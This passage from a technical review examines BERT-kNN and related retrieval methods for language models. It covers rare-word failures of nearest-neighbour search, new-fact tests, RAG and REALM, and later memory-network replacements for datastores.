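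The search still helped overall, lowering perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68. To see which words benefited, Nishida and colleagues compared the probability that the search gave each correct word with the probability from GPT2-XL. The search helps with a word only if it gives that word a higher probability than the model does. On average, it gave a lower one for words with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences in the datastore, and the shortfall was largest below 1,000. These are some of their examples:

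| Correct word | Occurrences in datastore | Search | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 |

With a search weight of 0.25, "FreeBSD" falls from 0.32 to about 0.25, while "song" rises from 0.42 to about 0.45. Changing the number of neighbors or the distance scaling didn't remove the pattern.

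The immediate cause is that the search often fails to find the word. Even with 1,024 neighbors, words that occur fewer than ten times were absent from the results more than half the time, and an absent word gets a probability of zero. Nishida and colleagues trace this to three properties of the datastore. The embeddings stored with a rare word are more unevenly scattered. They are also mixed in with the embeddings of other words, and for a word with fewer than ten occurrences, the nearest neighbor of a stored pair usually carries a different word. Finally, compression, which the system needs to keep the datastore manageable, distorts the embeddings of rare words more. The effect of compression seems minor, since the correlation between a word's compression error and its benefit from the search was only −0.20.

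This doesn't refute the claim about BERT-kNN. A possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that Nishida and colleagues count how often the answer *word* occurs, and a rare fact can have a common word as its answer. Few texts mention where Hans Gefors was born, but many mention Stockholm. LAMA's answers also repeat a lot. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted only 2,017 different answers among the 34,000 questions of T-REx.

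That can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold of 100,000 is so high that even "song" falls below it, and most city names presumably occur less often than "song". The article filter probably matters more. A rare word competes with 117 million stored tokens in kNN-LM, but only with the few hundred from the selected articles in BERT-kNN, which compares them without compression. When Kassner and Schütze removed the filter, which makes BERT-kNN much more like kNN-LM, its score fell slightly below that of BERT alone.

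Results from another system suggest that the embeddings are part of the problem. In *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, Min, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained NPM, a masked model that fills blanks only with phrases found in a text collection. BERT-kNN and kNN-LM reuse embeddings from models trained to predict words. NPM's training instead pulls the embedding of a blank toward other occurrences of the missing phrase and pushes it away from everything else. Min and colleagues report that NPM does particularly well on rare facts and rare words, such as "Thessaloniki", which its vocabulary splits into four tokens. BERT-kNN can't return a multi-token answer like this because its datastore holds only single tokens.

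### Facts from pages created in 2020

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT-kNN could answer questions about facts that BERT had never been trained on. They used recent copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia to collect 34,637 facts from the T-REx relations that had a Wikipedia page created after January 1, 2020. They embedded the new articles and added them to the datastore without changing BERT. BERT alone scored 18.8, the search alone 21.5 and the mixture 27.1.

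The gain of 8.3 points shows the practical advantage of a datastore, which can take in new text without any training. Unlike on GoogleRE, the mixture also clearly beats the search. The search does much worse than its 34.4 on T-REx, and one likely reason is that each T-REx fact has a matching passage in Wikipedia, while Kassner and Schütze's selection required only that a page exist. A new page may be too short to state the fact.

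BERT's own score of 18.8 on the new facts is surprising. BERT dates from 2018, so it can't have read these pages, yet it reached almost two thirds of its T-REx score. Guessing could account for much of this. Always giving a relation's most common answer scores 22.0 on T-REx, and names offer further clues. Running the same baseline on the new facts would show how much of the 18.8 needs another explanation.

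BERT may also have read about some of the subjects elsewhere, because a new page can cover an old subject. Onoe and colleagues point out that someone can add an ancient queen to Wikidata in 2022. Pages on current subjects often appear late too. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) compared Wikipedia with the *New York Times* and found that mentions of a subject peaked about a year before its page appeared. A politician whose page dates from January 2020 may have been in other articles for years. The test therefore shows that BERT-kNN can use pages added after BERT's training, but it doesn't isolate events that happened after that training.

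Onoe and colleagues built a test that comes closer to this. They dated each subject by its origin, such as a product's announcement or an organization's founding, and left out people, because someone may become prominent decades after birth. They gave language models sentences with a missing phrase, with and without the first sentence of the subject's Wikipedia article. Adding that sentence lowered T5's perplexity from 19.43 to 13.60 on subjects from 2020 and 2021, which T5 could not have encountered in training, but only from 13.02 to 11.04 on popular subjects.

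## BERT-kNN among other ways of adding outside text

Retrieved text can be added to a language model's input or to its output. BERT-kNN adds it at the output. BERT answers the question without processing any of the articles, and the search results then shift the probabilities. The alternative is to put the text next to the question in the input, so the model processes both together.

### Giving BERT a paragraph to read

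Petroni and colleagues tried the second method on LAMA in May 2020, the month of the first BERT-kNN draft. They used BERT-large without further training and gave it each question and one Wikipedia paragraph, separated by a special token. The paragraph was the top result from DrQA's retrieval system, which BERT-kNN also uses to search for articles. For comparison, they repeated the test with the Wikipedia passage that LAMA provides for each question, cut to five sentences.

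| Dataset | BERT-large alone (P@1, %) | With retrieved paragraph | With LAMA's passage | BERT-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleRE | 10.5 | 40.8 | 78.0 | 48.6 |
| T-REx | 32.3 | 43.1 | 62.6 | 38.7 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 34.3 | 61.7 | 24.9 |

BERT-large with a retrieved paragraph averages 42.9 over the 44 relations of GoogleRE and T-REx ((3 × 40.8 + 41 × 43.1) / 44), compared with 39.4 for BERT-kNN. This weakens Kassner and Schütze's claim that BERT-kNN "sets a new state-of-the-art" on LAMA. They cite the retrieved-paragraph study as concurrent work and explain how its method differs, but don't compare scores.

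The comparison is loose, however. BERT-large has three times as many weights as the BERT-base model inside BERT-kNN, and its answers came from a smaller vocabulary, which makes the questions slightly easier. BERT-kNN had the advantage in retrieval, since it could search three whole articles or the subject's own page. The two methods improved their models by almost the same amount. The paragraph raised BERT-large's average by 12.1 points, from 30.8, and the search raised BERT-base's by 11.7, from 27.7. A fair comparison would need to run both methods on the same model with the same articles.

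On birth dates, the reading method fails mainly at finding the right text. BERT-large named the right year for 1.4 percent of people by itself, 43.1 percent with the retrieved paragraph and 98.1 percent with LAMA's passage, so it could nearly always pick out the date when given the right text. BERT-kNN's draft version searched five whole articles per question but got only 39.7 percent of the dates. It probably had the right sentence available more often than BERT-large did but lost it in the vote among similar contexts.

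Reading also allows a model to ignore bad text. Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large misleading passages, each about a different subject with a different answer, and its average score fell by only 0.5 points. When they removed the separation between question and passage, it fell by 12.4 points. They attribute the difference to a second task in BERT's training, judging whether one passage follows another. BERT-large classified about 90 percent of the retrieved paragraphs as a continuation of the question, but only 10 to 14 percent of the misleading passages. RoBERTa, a similar model trained without that task, was easier to mislead. BERT-kNN has no such check on its articles.

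A retrieved paragraph can help even when it doesn't contain the answer. On T-REx, adding retrieved paragraphs corrected 17.2 percent of BERT-large's answers and turned 6.3 percent from right to wrong. Nearly a fifth of the corrections came from paragraphs that didn't contain the answer. BERT-kNN's search can't help when the answer is missing from the text it retrieves.

The two methods can be combined because BERT-kNN doesn't change BERT's input. A system could add a paragraph to the input and still mix the search results into the output. Kassner and Schütze suggest a similar combination with models that take entity vectors as input, such as E-BERT, but don't test it.

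### Training the search

Neither of these systems learns which text is useful. Two others from 2020 do: REALM, by Guu and colleagues, and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), by Lewis and colleagues. Both represent the question and each stored passage by an embedding, retrieve the passages closest to the question, and have a language model read them. They train the retriever and the reader together by treating the right passage as unknown and averaging over the candidates:

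p(answer | question) = Σ p(passage | question) · p(answer | question, passage)

The retriever supplies the first factor and the reader the second. Training adjusts both to make the known answer more probable. Suppose the retriever gives passage A a probability of 0.2 and passage B 0.8, while the reader gives the known answer a probability of 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B. The answer's total probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The answer is more probable than this given A and less probable given B, so training shifts the retriever toward A, even though no one has labeled A as the right passage.

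REALM applies this while the model is still learning to fill in blanks, so it needs no question-answer pairs at that stage. RAG applies it later, during training on a specific task, and can write answers of any length.

BERT-kNN avoids all this work. It needed only 610 questions to choose its settings, and its stored embeddings never go out of date because BERT doesn't change. REALM has to recompute its stored embeddings during training, because training changes how it embeds passages. Systems with a trained retriever can also add new articles by embedding the new passages.

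BERT-kNN's drawback is that it has to search with embeddings BERT learned for a different purpose. A trained retriever can learn to give "Hans Gefors" more weight than "was born in" when it looks for a birthplace, while BERT-kNN relies on a keyword search for that. Kassner makes the same comparison in the dissertation, noting that RAG doesn't need a two-stage search.

### Showing users the source of an answer

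Kassner and Schütze also hoped the search could help explain answers, because its predictions come from retrieved contexts, which a system could show to users as justification. They left this to future work.

In BERT-kNN, it is possible to calculate how much each context contributed to an answer. In the Hans Gefors example, the search supplied 0.30 of Stockholm's final probability of 0.36, and a system could list the sentences that contributed to that 0.30, with each one's share. When a model reads a paragraph instead, a user can see the paragraph but not how much the answer depended on it. Methods for finding supporting evidence usually start after a model has answered, as Kassner notes, but BERT-kNN uses the evidence to calculate the answer.

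But a sentence can contribute the right word without supporting the answer. In the kNN-LM example about the singer in "Carmen", the largest contribution came from a sentence about Mahler that was unrelated to the performance. BERT-kNN's article filter should make such cases rarer, but even an article about the right person may mention the right city for another reason. And if the answer comes from BERT's own prediction, there may be no relevant sentence to show.

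### Looking back from 2024

Kassner wrote the dissertation under Schütze's supervision, submitted it to LMU Munich in September 2024, and defended it in August 2025. By then, RAG had spread widely in industry. Kassner takes this as evidence that combining a model's weights with external text is practical, although the field still had no standard way to add new information to a model.

The dissertation describes two limits that apply to BERT-kNN. The improvements come from the system around the model, so BERT's own weights still don't contain the facts that the search retrieves. The experiments also used early models, mainly BERT, and the findings need retesting on larger ones. Later studies are relevant to both limits, though they don't build on BERT-kNN.

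### Do larger models recall their training text?

BERT failed to recall many facts from the Wikipedia text it had trained on. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) tested whether much larger models have the same problem. They trained five models on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematical texts. They then tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, with and without passages retrieved from the same collections.

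| Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | MMLU alone (%) | MMLU with retrieval (%) | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 147 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3× |
| 12.6 | 252 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2× |
| 23.3 | 503 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7× |
| 36.8 | 786 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2× |
| 77.8 | 1,573 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9× |

Fang and colleagues calculated the last column by fitting a curve to the scores without retrieval and using it to estimate how much computation a model would need to match its score with retrieval by training alone. On average, it would need 4.86 times as much. The advantage was smallest for the largest model, so it may be smaller still for today's leading models, which use far more computation.

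The full collections included some text that the models had not trained on. Fang and colleagues therefore gave the smallest model access to only the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6 percent, almost 10 points above its score without retrieval. They also found that about 14 percent of the MMLU test questions appeared in the collections, but removing the overlapping documents made little difference.

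Better recall explains only part of the gain. In science and mathematics, retrieval helped as much as using about 6 times the computation, but in the humanities it helped only as much as using 2.5 times. One would expect the opposite if retrieval mainly supplied facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional text may also help a model process the problem.

Fang and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is closer to LAMA. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5 percent correctly alone and 74.0 percent with retrieved passages. The researchers don't know exactly what Llama trained on, so they can't tell which facts it failed to recall and which it never encountered. The score also depended on the quality of the stored text. It was 59.1 percent with a standard version of Wikipedia and 69.0 percent with a version from the same month that preserved more tables and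 information boxes.

The study cites REALM and RAG but not kNN-LM or BERT-kNN. It independently supports Kassner and Schütze's observation that a model can benefit from looking things up in a text even after training on it.

### Replacing the datastore with a network

Other researchers have tried to put the search results back into a network's weights. *MLP Memory* and *Memory Decoder*, two 2025 papers from the same group in Shanghai, build on kNN-LM. The researchers run the neighbor search once for each position in a text, excluding that position from the matches, and save the resulting probabilities. They then train a network to reproduce those probabilities from the context and to predict the actual next word. In use, the network replaces the search in the interpolation formula.

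According to *MLP Memory*, a kNN-LM datastore for 5 billion tokens takes 40 terabytes, while the network that replaces it takes 4 gigabytes. That network receives an embedding from inside the language model, so it works only with that model. The network in *Memory Decoder* processes the text itself, so it works with any model that uses the same vocabulary. With 124 million weights, it lowered the perplexity of GPT2-small on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 13.36, while the actual search lowered it to 15.62. It also made a model's predictions 28 percent slower, while the search more than doubled the time.

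*MLP Memory* also tested question answering, which is closer to BERT-kNN's task. These are average scores on five sets of questions for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 32.12 |
| With kNN-LM's search | 32.57 |
| With retrieved passages in the input | 33.38 |
| With the trained network | 36.06 |

Surprisingly, the network beats kNN-LM, the method it imitates, by 3.5 points. *MLP Memory* suggests that the network captures richer relationships between contexts, but the gain could also come from the setup. The researchers tuned the network's interpolation weight for each task but fixed kNN-LM's at 0.1. They also trained the network on the actual next words as well as the search results. The small benefit from retrieved passages depends on the setup too, since such passages helped Llama a lot on SimpleQA.

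Replacing the datastore gives up two of BERT-kNN's advantages. The network can't take in a new article without more training, and it has no stored sentences to show a user.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, extended the method to a memory network with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. This required searching 207 billion stored embeddings, which they compressed and divided among many processors. Adding the network to Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, raised its average on 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34. That is slightly above the 37.24 of Pythia-12B, which has about 12 billion weights, compared with about 7.3 billion for the small model and the memory combined.

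But the memory network is itself a large language model. Wei and colleagues started with the finished Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30 by itself, and then trained it on the 300 billion tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adding a stronger model, whether or not it imitates a search. They tested this possibility with smaller, specialized memories on a biology benchmark and a legal one. Training the memory to imitate the search helped on both, but much more on the biology benchmark. There, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 with an added network trained in the ordinary way on the same text, and 23.2 with one trained to imitate the search. The corresponding scores on the legal benchmark were 26.9, 29.1 and 30.8.

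The memory network also recalled its training text better than an ordinarily trained network of the same size. When Wei and colleagues removed a four-word phrase from biology training examples, the memory network restored it exactly 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.6 percent for the other network.

*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of a trained memory but drops the neighbor search. Its method combines the two ways of adding text. During training, Mistral-7B makes predictions after reading passages found by a keyword search. The memory network learns to adjust the predictions that Mistral-7B makes without the passages to match those it makes with them. After training, the system needs no passages. On a small part of Wikipedia, the method reduced the storage needed to prepare for training from 602 to 32 gibibytes. The design follows *MLP Memory*,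 so it descends indirectly from kNN-LM. Neither paper cites BERT-kNN.

Han and colleagues also examined how a confident search can overturn a correct answer, a weakness BERT-kNN shares. In their data, the neighbor search put at least 95 percent of the probability on a single word at 87 percent of positions, compared with 24 percent for the model reading passages. They also changed how the memory combines with the model. BERT-kNN and *MLP Memory* average probabilities, so a model that gives a word 99.9 percent probability has hardly more influence than one that gives it 99 percent. Han and colleagues instead add the memory's output to the model's scores before these become probabilities. This makes the ratios between probabilities count, so 99.9 percent protects the model's answer much more than 99 percent does.

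On 38,627 questions, Han and colleagues' memory corrected 704 of Mistral's wrong answers but made 381 right answers wrong, a small net gain of 0.84 percentage points. The network from *MLP Memory* corrected 633 and made 482 wrong, for a smaller gain of 0.39 points. When Han and colleagues trained both kinds of memory on the same targets, the new way of combining predictions preserved more correct answers but fixed fewer wrong ones, and the difference in overall score was too small to distinguish from chance.
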